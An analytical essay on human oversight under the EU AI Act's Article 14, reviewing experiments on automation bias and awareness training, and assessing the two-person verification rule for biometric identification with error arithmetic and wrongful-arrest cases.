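Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They gave people a prediction to use in a personnel decision about teachers, along with other information that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often in any of the experiments, so the study found no evidence that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts.

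In the second experiment, ordinary citizens showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The third experiment used civil servants, who showed neither this preference for stereotypical advice nor a special deference to algorithms. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

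An American experiment provides some further support for selective adherence. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a laboratory version of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Participants saw the algorithm's risk score before giving their own. They did worse than the algorithm and were harsher towards certain groups, which amplified the algorithm's existing bias. Overseers who correct outputs only when they conflict with their own prejudices can have a seemingly adequate override rate and still make the decisions less fair.

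Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Barot's main example is a set of forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which participants forgave human mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. After watching an algorithm make predictions, including some wrong ones, participants tended to prefer human predictions, even though these had up to twice the error rate and even when participants had seen the algorithm do better overall.

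Article 14 names only the first tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading this as a choice to tolerate some human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to the machine. That choice is easier to defend when the system's advice is only slightly better than the person's own judgement. In the knee experiment, a non-specialist who rejected the AI on principle would have given up an accuracy gain of about 16 percentage points.

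### What reconciles the findings

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Dratsch and colleagues tested whether wrong advice leads radiologists to wrong answers. Both results can hold if people are too ready to follow advice from any source. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Barot also reviews, supports this explanation. Doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses less accurate under either label.

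Barot also infers that the doctors may have followed the advice because they saw it before forming their own view. If so, the order in which people see advice and form a view matters as much as their attitude to technology. The outcome for the applicant with the foreign nursing diploma is the same whether the recruiter follows the ranking because a computer produced it or because it was the first opinion she saw.

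How easily people can see errors probably explains much of the rest. Participants in the forecasting experiments saw predictions fail and lost confidence. The mammogram readers first received ten correct suggestions and later had to find the wrong ones themselves. In another laboratory task, an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more than an aid that stopped working, presumably because everyone could see that the second had failed. Barot adds that people rarely revise their opinion of a system once they have formed it, so the first weeks of use could matter a great deal.

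If the tool ranks a poor candidate at the top and the hospital hires him, the recruiter will hear about it, but if it ranks an excellent nurse at the bottom, she won't find out because the nurse will work elsewhere. She could come to distrust the tool's recommendations but keep trusting its rejections, and so show both algorithm aversion and automation bias.

Expertise reduced harmful deference in all three imaging experiments that included wrong outputs, though to different degrees. It helps most when the expert can judge the case directly from the material on the screen. Familiarity with AI is less clearly useful. Barot reports that in a study of psychiatric treatment decisions by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), clinicians who knew such systems better followed recommendations less often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

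High stakes can give people a reason to check carefully, but they can also discourage disagreement. If the organisation will blame a recruiter for overruling the tool but never for following it, accepting the ranking is the safe choice for her. Barot also finds that people who have very little time follow the algorithm closely. The hospital's recruiter, who has 72 seconds per application, would have little incentive to disagree and little time to find a reason to.

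### From the laboratory to the job

Experiments usually include many system errors so that researchers have enough to measure. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, and the flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events. A deployed system may fail much less often. If so, the low-prevalence effect suggests that people who oversee it daily would catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did, and the breast-screening comparison provides some support for this.

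Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, which tend to occur in cases that are hard for people too. In the knee experiment, where the AI made its own mistakes, unaided clinicians were wrong on about 23% of the readings that the AI got wrong and about 12% of those it got right. An experiment that plants errors in easy cases will therefore make human oversight look better than it is. However, if the system in an experiment is implausibly untrustworthy, that could also discourage checking for reasons that would not exist at work.

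People who check AI outputs as part of their job have other advantages over study participants. They are responsible for real patients or applicants, can consult colleagues and may know how the system tends to behave. The clinicians in Beijing read 200 scans, looking for a single diagnosis, and examined no patients, so they lacked the evidence a doctor gets from feeling that a patient's knee is unstable.

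Making people responsible for decisions does not reliably make them check, however. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues observed professional pilots in simulated flights with automation failures. Telling pilots that they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who reported that they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may reflect differences between the pilots themselves. An employer can more easily make an overseer formally responsible for every decision than make her feel accountable.

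People's own accounts are also a poor guide to how closely they checked. Some of the pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. After the knee experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all knew that the AI could be wrong but denied that it had misled them.

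## Does making overseers aware of automation bias reduce it?

The clinicians in the knee experiment knew that the AI could be wrong, but this did not fully protect them. The awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) relies on similar knowledge. In the most direct test of awareness as a remedy, students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong recommendations than students given ordinary instructions, but they were not measurably better at noticing problems the system failed to flag.

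### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The draft that the European Commission published on 21 April 2021 already mentioned automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative record for the reason it was included and found little. The proposal noted that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had called in October 2020 for greater efforts against bias, but the discussion stayed general. Two of the draft's recitals also dealt with bias but gave no specific example of automation bias.

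In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that AI can then gain more autonomy than its designers intended while people lose chances to build their own skills. It called for safety by design and for human oversight based on appropriate training, "in order to overcome such automation bias".

The final recitals contain no such explanation. Lawyers can use this history to argue either way, because the Parliament wanted to overcome the bias but the Act as adopted mentions only awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human thinking), so there is no precedent to settle the point. An early commentary, *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI*, called making overseers aware of the bias a "seemingly small requirement" that would be difficult to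 meet.

### Two readings of the awareness duty

On the narrow reading, the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool meets Article 14(4)(b) if it explains automation bias in a paragraph of the manual and adds a line under each ranked list warning users that they may rely on the list too heavily. "Aware" describes what a recruiter knows, and she can know about a bias without deciding any better. The legislature used stronger verbs in Article 14(2), "preventing or minimising" risks, but did not use them for automation bias. The word "enabled" also supports this reading because it limits the firm's responsibility.

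Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. They suggest that the wording is weak because researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and what reduces it.

Laux and Ruschemeier prefer the wide reading, under which the provider must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. They rely on Article 14(1), which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". They argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether an awareness measure works. They add that the point of making people aware of a bias is to make it less common. If awareness is not enough, the provider would have to adopt further measures that are proportionate and based on current research.

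The structure of the article supports their position. Article 14(4) presents the five capacities as a way of implementing the first three paragraphs, so the standard of effectiveness arguably applies to each capacity. The word "remain" also supports it, because a paragraph that the recruiter reads on her first day is unlikely to keep her aware a year later.

Their argument is convincing about awareness itself. A firm that must enable awareness effectively should find out whether recruiters read, understand and remember its notice. But it doesn't follow that recruiters must also rely less on the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for limiting its measures against automation bias to raising awareness, and that criticism accepts much of the narrow reading of Article 14(4)(b).

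A regulator could avoid stretching the word "aware" by treating serious over-reliance as a breach of the general duty in Article 14(1). The firm would then have to act if its recruiters approved every ranking unread, even if they could all define automation bias. How much the choice of reading matters depends partly on whether notices work. If they reliably reduced over-reliance, a firm that complied with the narrow reading would usually satisfy the wide one too.

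### Telling people about the bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested awareness training in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The experiment used the simulated flight task from the 1999 study, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions, but this time 144 students worked alone or in pairs.

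The researchers gave each student one of three versions of the training. They told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second group that they must check every instruction. They gave the third group the same requirement as the second, and also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to prevent both.

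| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Students had to check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Students had to check and learned about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the training about automation bias made a statistically significant difference. This result is the best experimental support for Article 14(4)(b), because ordering students to check without explaining the bias had no reliable effect. But the students who received the training still followed more than two in five wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

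The training had no measurable effect on omission errors. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Working in pairs did not measurably reduce either kind of error.

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and this made no measurable difference either. The prompt appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't show students which ones needed checking. The line of text under the ranked list is probably the cheapest measure available to the software firm, but it has the same weakness and is more like this prompt than the training that worked.

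The students started the test flights after only a five-minute practice session, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. The recruiter may use the tool for years after her course.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Cutting commission errors by a third would still be useful, if the effect carried over from students in a simulator to recruiters at work.

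### Letting trainees see the system fail

Trainees may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with help from a fault-diagnosis aid. The researchers recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting the aid's advice, rather than relying on self-reports. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

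*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a companion experiment, tested whether experiencing an aid's failures has an effect beyond that of a warning. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and suggested a diagnosis and a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. During training, about half of the students also met two faults that set off no alarm, while the others practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

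In the test that followed, the aid announced nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. So did 80% of the students who had only heard about failures, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is very large. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. Experiencing one failure during the test had apparently helped the first group more than the warning had.

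The benefit did not extend to checking the aid's diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had looked up only about 60% of the information they needed to verify the earlier, correct diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

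The hospital's tool ranks applicants and marks those whose professional registration has lapsed. A training session about badly ranked nurses would probably make the recruiter check rankings more closely, but not look for expired registrations that the tool failed to mark. The hospital would have to show her both kinds of failure. It can't leave this to experience on the job, because she will seldom hear about a good nurse she rejected. The software firm could supply realistic examples from its own tests, which would do more to make her aware of automation bias than a definition in the manual.

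### Physicians with AI training

Many employers will probably try to meet their training duties with a general course on AI. The 2025 trial with physicians who had taken such a course shows that automation bias can persist afterwards. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) write in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, that they aimed to measure how far physicians accept wrong output from ChatGPT. The group that received planted errors had a mean diagnostic score 11.6 percentage points lower than the other group. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a larger gap, 18.3 points, in how often the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct.

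The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial cannot support that claim because all the physicians had taken the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, we cannot tell how much, if at all, the course reduced the harm from the planted errors. AI-Rx also attributes the gap between the groups to "AI exposure", but both groups received recommendations from a language model. The gap therefore measures the harm from wrong recommendations, not the effect of using AI.

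As of 2026, there is still little evidence on courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, describes research on automation bias at this stage of training as limited. The pilot combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the group behind the 2025 trial, tested reminders during the work itself. It randomised 72 physicians, all with AI training, who each evaluated six patient cases. The registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences describes an intervention that combined information about the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Unlike the word "Verify", such a signal can show physicians which cases most need checking. It only works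 if they act on it, though, and the knee-scan clinicians were misled most often when the AI showed low confidence.

### Why knowledge may not be enough

People tend to recognise a bias more easily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. A recruiter can agree with everything in a course on over-reliance and still think it applies to her colleagues rather than to her. She may also find it hard to notice her own over-reliance, because following a ranking out of habit can feel the same as following it for good reasons.

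Lapses of attention are a further difficulty, because people don't choose when they happen. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A recruiter who understands automation bias can still be distracted by other work, such as answering the phone.

This may explain why Skitka's training reduced only commission errors. An informed student may remember to check a wrong instruction when it appears on the screen. But if the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds her to check, so she has to watch the gauges all the time.

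Some people check an aid's advice and still follow it when it is wrong. In the life-support experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up all the information they needed to refute it. A reminder to check would not have helped these students, who may have misread the information or trusted the aid's interpretation more than their own.

### Warnings can create too much doubt

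A warning that works too well can make people reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that if overseers did this systematically, they would replace one bias with another and lose much of the benefit of using AI. The flight experiment provides little evidence about this danger because its reported results concern only the events on which the aid failed. The students could also safely ignore the aid as long as they read the accurate gauges, whereas the recruiter has no instrument that is always right.

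A warning could easily do net harm. In the knee-scan experiment, the AI corrected clinicians 833 times and misled them 132 times. If a warning reduced the misleading cases by a third, as the training did for wrong instructions in the flight task, it would prevent 44 mistakes. That gain would disappear if the warning also led clinicians to reject 44 of the 833 corrections, or about 5%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they may not be, but the better the system is, the smaller the share of corrections clinicians would have to wrongly reject to cancel the benefit.

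Training on specific failures may carry less of this risk. In the life-support experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more closely but did not check its diagnoses any more than the others did. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey conclude that operators can distinguish between functions that differ in reliability. If so, the narrow effect of such training would limit its harm as well as its benefit. But Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spreads from one function to another, and they cite other work in which a single failure drastically reduced trust.

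If people can keep their doubts specific, the firm should tell recruiters that its tool often misreads foreign nursing diplomas, not just that people tend to trust computers too much. This warning gives recruiters a reason to open the files with those diplomas without giving them a new reason to doubt the rest.

### Why the Act names only one bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can also distort oversight. A recruiter who likes one applicant may dismiss the system's low ranking of that applicant without considering the reasons for it. Article 14(4)(b) does not cover that mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier call the Act's approach highly selective and point out that automation bias may be a minor problem in some settings. They would have preferred a rule that covered all cognitive biases in human oversight and that providers could adapt to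 the context.

They reply on the legislature's behalf that the Act accepts some human error to preserve human autonomy, since a person who wrongly overrules the system has at least made the decision herself. This reply has some support in the Parliament's opinion, where the Parliament warned about AI going beyond its supporting role.

The reply is less persuasive from the applicant's point of view. The autonomy belongs to the recruiter, and a nurse loses the job whether the recruiter trusted a bad ranking or ignored a good one. The reply also fits poorly with Article 14(2)'s aim of reducing risks through oversight. If a recruiter hears only about the danger of trusting the tool, she may feel justified in overruling it whenever it contradicts her prejudices.

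The omission of confirmation bias has limited legal consequences if Article 14(1) is read broadly. A firm whose screen encourages that bias could still breach the general duty of effective oversight, although a regulator would have no specific wording to cite.

### AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 of the Act places a separate AI literacy duty on providers and deployers of AI systems in every risk class. The duty has been in force since February 2025. In its original form, it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

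The Digital Omnibus replaced that wording. Providers and deployers now "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" for any individual. They must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the system will be used.

According to the recitals, businesses had reported that strict obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and the duty was a particular burden for smaller companies. The Commission and the member states must now support companies' efforts. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

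The change from "ensure" to "support" is smaller than it looks, because the old text already required only a best effort. The loss of "sufficient" matters more, because that word gave authorities a benchmark. Under the old text, an authority could have asked whether an hour-long video left a hospital's staff with sufficient knowledge of automation bias. Under the new text, the hospital can answer that the video supported the development of their knowledge.

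The hospital can't use that answer for the recruiter it assigns to oversee the CV-ranking tool. The Omnibus amended Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26, so from December 2027 she must still have the "necessary" training. If that includes training on automation bias, the experiments suggest that she should practise on wrong outputs as well as hear about them.

The Commission's new power to limit AI Act requirements for medical devices and some other regulated products covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's awareness duty in Article 14 but not the deployer's training duty in Article 26. A hospital, for example, could therefore still have to train the overseer of a diagnostic system even if the manufacturer no longer had to meet Article 14(4)(b) in full.

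Article 26(2) covers only the training of people with an oversight role. A hiring manager who picks interviewees from the ranked list can be as prone to automation bias as the recruiter, but if the hospital has not assigned him oversight, he falls under the weaker Article 4. The same is true of staff who use systems outside the high-risk class, and of recruiters whose tool was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly since.

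## What does the two-person rule for biometric identification require, and does it catch errors?

To guard against one reviewer's mistakes, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of the system's false matches, two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would both confirm 4% of them, but two who tended to make the same mistakes might both confirm 12%. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how separately the reviewers work, which the Act does not define. Police and border authorities may be exempt from the rule.

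### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. Suppose a man throws a flare in a football stadium, and the operator compares his face on CCTV with a database of known offenders. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a search like this as remote biometric identification, because the man takes no active part in it. The database can hold as little as one person's data, and the system can use voice, gait or typing rhythm instead of a face. The operator still needs a basis for the search in data protection law, because the classification does not make it lawful.

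Point 1(a) excludes one-to-one verification, in which a system only confirms that people are who they claim to be. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport chip is therefore outside the rule. If the gate also checks her face against a criminal database, the Commission considers this to be remote biometric identification.

The condition about active involvement also excludes many searches of whole databases. The European Commission gives the examples of a stadium that scans faces at the entrance for banned fans, police who compare a custody photograph with a database, and a checkpoint that scans visitors' faces against a terrorism watchlist. In each case, the person knowingly stands in front of the camera. So the stadium operator would need two people to identify the flare-thrower from footage, but not to turn away a fan whom the entrance camera mistakes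 for a banned one. Better photographs at the entrance should make such mistakes rarer, but they won't help a fan who looks like someone on the list.

The Commission refers to a recital that justifies excluding verification systems on the ground that they probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights. That reasoning fits unlocking a phone but is much less convincing for a watchlist checkpoint, where a false match could lead to a police interview.

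A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes identification as a search through an entire population and uses "recognition" for a comparison with a limited, preselected group. On that description, a search against a list of 200 banned fans might not count as identification. Under the Commission's draft, whether a search counts as identification does not depend on the size of the list. AESIA plans to update its guide in line with the Commission's guidelines and the Digital Omnibus.

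### What the two people have to do

Article 14(5) requires the provider to choose oversight measures that "ensure" the deployer takes no action without two confirmations. This wording is stronger than that of the awareness duty in Article 14(4), which only requires that overseers be "enabled". A provider could comply with a software lock that hides the suspect's name from everyone but the two users checking the match until both have confirmed it from their own accounts. The rule covers any "action or decision" based on the identification, so the stadium operator would need both confirmations before sending a steward to stop the man, as well as before banning him.

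Recital 73 gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page says the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one may be the person who operates the system. The stadium's camera operator could therefore confirm a match from his own search, and a security contractor could give the second confirmation. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

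Article 14(5) requires each person to verify the match as well as confirm it, and somebody who sees a colleague's approval and adds his own has only confirmed it. The recital only describes how a deployer may record the verifications, so it does not imply that two clicks a few seconds apart are enough.

The rule is less clear about what the two people must verify when the system returns a ranked list of candidates, as many police systems do. Suppose the camera operator picks the seventh face out of twenty and sends it with the CCTV image to the contractor. The contractor never considers the other nineteen faces, and he knows the software has already suggested this one and a colleague has chosen it. The two confirmations would be more separate if each reviewer received the full list and could answer that none of the faces matched.

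The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum content of the logs. For each use, the system must be able to record the start and end times, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the results. It doesn't expressly have to record each person's answer, how long each person looked, or whether one could see the other's answer. An authority could tell from such a log that two people took part, but not whether the second one examined the face.

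AESIA tells deployers to adopt a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people, but it doesn't explain what "separate" means either.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Both people need the "necessary competence", which is hard to find for this task. People easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but comparing two images of a stranger is much harder. According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people have error rates of up to 20% even when the photographs are high-quality, uniformly lit and similar in pose and expression. Accuracy falls further under time pressure, and over a long session people get worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people.

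People who match faces professionally are not necessarily better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a second test they were no more accurate than students. Some officers performed very well, but accuracy was unrelated to training or years in the job.

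The same research group then tested people who review the output of face recognition software, which is closer to the situation in Article 14(5). The software screens passport applications for fraud by comparing an applicant's photograph with a large database and listing the most similar faces. A person then decides whether the applicant is among them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

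These errors include missed matches as well as wrong choices, so they don't show how often people confirm false matches. The task is hard partly because the software searches thousands or millions of faces for the ones that look most like the target, so the wrong candidates tend to be lookalikes. A larger database will usually contain closer lookalikes, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

A deployer can therefore tell little about a reviewer's competence from a job title and a certificate. The stadium operator would do better to test its reviewers on pairs of faces whose identities it knows.

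### How the software's answer affects the reviewer

Reviewers also see the software's conclusion, and this changes their judgement. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people compared pairs of faces already labelled on the screen as the same person or different people. Their accuracy fell when the label was wrong.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) investigated how the labels have this effect. More than 300 volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw a label with an earlier decision, supposedly made by either a computer or a person. The labels shifted ratings by about one step on the scale, whatever their supposed source. Yet the volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with or without labels. They had evidently kept looking at the faces, but the label changed how much resemblance they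 required before calling two faces a match.

A warning to pay attention would do little about a shift of this kind. The shift also affects both reviewers under Article 14(5). The system passes on only the cases it classifies as matches, so every case reaches them with that implied label, and both will probably accept a weaker resemblance than they otherwise would.

### What a second person adds

Some research on faces supports the two-person rule. In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) found across four experiments that pairs were consistently more accurate than individuals. A pair was usually as accurate as its better member, and when the task was difficult, it was more accurate than either member alone. In two of the experiments, people who had started with low accuracy also improved when they later worked alone.

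However, the pairs in those experiments worked together, without first seeing an algorithm's answer. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) is closer to the legal rule because it combined answers that people had given individually. Students performed the passport-screening task from the 2015 study. Selecting those with high scores on face-matching tests improved accuracy only slightly, and statistically combining several people's answers helped more. Averaging answers differs from requiring both people to say yes, but the improvement suggests that people make partly different mistakes with faces.

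Studies of people who monitor automation are less encouraging. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) compared professional pilots flying a simulator alone with two-person crews. The crews made about as many automation-related errors as the solo pilots, which matches the earlier result for student pairs. Two people who watch the same display with the same expectations can easily overlook the same thing.

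Sharing a task can also reduce the effort each person makes, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant automation monitoring*, found that people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less often and missed more of its failures than people who monitored it alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half of them worked on boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot had missed the last five defects, and this half found an average of 3.3 of them, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups spent about the same time looking and covered about the same area, so those who relied on the robot may have looked at defects without noticing them.

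In these monitoring studies, people mostly had to notice something the automation had not flagged. A face reviewer sees the suspected match and must answer a direct question about it, so he has less opportunity to ignore it. He may still look less critically if he expects a colleague to catch his mistakes, and the colleague may be relying on him in the same way.

### The arithmetic of two confirmations

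How much the second reviewer helps depends on how often each reviewer is wrong and how often they are wrong together. Let *p* be the probability that a reviewer wrongly confirms a false match, and *ρ* the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. The correlation is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if they always make the same ones. The probability that both confirm a false match is then:

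p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer's chance of confirming a false match, *p*, is 20%, two independent reviewers both confirm it in 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12% (4% plus half of 16%). The second reviewer then has a 60% chance of repeating the first reviewer's mistake.

The rule can also make a deployer miss more true matches than it would with one reviewer. Because both reviewers must confirm a match, the deployer loses every true match that either of them wrongly rejects.

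| | One reviewer | Two, independent errors | Two, correlation 0.5 | Two, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| True matches lost | 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |

Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 800 are false. A single reviewer would confirm 160 false matches and 180 true ones, so nearly half of the people the deployer acted against would be the wrong person. Two independent reviewers would both confirm 32 false matches and 162 true ones, which lowers the share of wrong people to about one in six. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both confirm 96 false matches and 171 true ones, and the share would be more than a third.

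Social loafing could cancel the benefit. If sharing the task raised the share of false matches each reviewer confirms from 20% to 30%, and their errors still correlated at 0.5, both would confirm 19.5% of false matches, barely fewer than the 20% confirmed by one reviewer working alone.

The 20%, the 10% and the correlation of 0.5 are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured all three for people who review real face recognition matches. But some correlation is almost inevitable, because both reviewers compare the same blurred image with the same lookalike. If one reviewer mistakes the two faces for the same person, the other is more likely than average to do so too.

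### What "separately" has to mean

A deployer can't do much about the blurred image, but it can remove other reasons for the two reviewers to agree, most obviously that the second can see the first one's answer. Howard and colleagues found that a label attributed to a person influenced volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer, so a colleague's "confirmed" is likely to influence the second reviewer too. For "separately" to add anything to the requirement of two people, it must at least mean that neither reviewer sees the other's answer before recording their own. The provider can cheaply build this restriction into the software.

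Ideally, neither reviewer should see the software's similarity score before answering. A score of 98% would push both towards confirming the match. Article 14(5) does not mention the score, and the provider might object that Article 14(4)(c) requires overseers to be able to interpret the output. The software could address both concerns by showing each reviewer the score only after they have answered. If a reviewer then changes their answer, the log should keep both versions.

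Keeping the two reviewers completely separate would give up the benefit that Dowsett and Burton found when people worked together. The reviewers could answer separately first and then discuss the cases where they disagree. It is doubtful whether an answer that a reviewer changes after discussion still counts as a separate confirmation. A cautious deployer would treat the first "no" as final, even though this loses more true matches.

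Separating the reviewers doesn't prevent social loafing, because each still knows that the other exists. Psychologists have found that people work harder in a group when others can identify what each person contributed. Under Article 12, the log records who the reviewers were, but that will probably make little difference unless it also records their answers and somebody checks those answers against what turned out to be true.

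### When several people confirm the wrong face

The best-known field study of human review is Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They observed six deployments in which cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 16 matches not credible and 26 credible. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

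If all 16 rejected matches were false, the officers accepted nearly half of the false matches (14 of 30), even without counting the people they lost. That is more than twice the rate assumed in the table. Fussey and Murray saw that officers tended to presume they should intervene after a match. Under Article 14(5), a stop would already be an action that needs two confirmations. The police could answer that a stop is itself a way to check the match, since a person can usually prove who he is within minutes, but someone wrongly matched has still been stopped in public because of a software error.

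The technology has improved a lot since then. In its report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts out of 2,077, from more than three million faces scanned. These figures are the force's own and cover live cameras that compare people with a limited watchlist. Searching a large database with a poor CCTV image is harder.

Detroit's police had something close to a two-person rule for face searches. Under a 2019 policy, a second examiner and a supervisor had to agree with a match before investigators received it as a lead. In February 2023, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. A face search had linked an old police photograph of her to a woman in petrol-station footage, and the victim had then picked her out of a set of photographs. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit nobody had described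 the carjacker as pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

In August 2025, The New York Times reported a similar case in New York, the arrest of Trevis Williams that April. Police ran a face search on CCTV images, and the victim then identified Williams from photographs. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

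In both cases, the victim's choice was open to the same error as the search, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected somebody who resembled the culprit, so a witness looking for a resemblance was likely to find one. More reviewers comparing the same faces could have made the same mistake. Woodruff's pregnancy should have stopped her arrest, and Williams's height and phone should have stopped his, but a face comparison would reveal none of these.

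We can't tell from these American arrests how common such failures are, because the public rarely hears about correct matches or about wrong ones that a reviewer stopped. But the arrests suggest that police often skip the other evidence. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

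### Evidence other than the face

Article 26(10) comes closer to requiring such evidence. When police use remote biometric identification on recorded material rather than live images, they may not take any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person "based solely on the output" of the system. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes this as an addition to human oversight under Article 14. Its examples of further analysis include checking whether the person was elsewhere at the time or could not be the suspect for another reason. Such a check would have found the phone data in Williams's case.

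Article 5(3) contains the same prohibition for live identification in public places, which police may use only under narrow exceptions. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that a police force must describe in its impact assessment how it will interpret the output, and should make clear what role a human has in verifying it.

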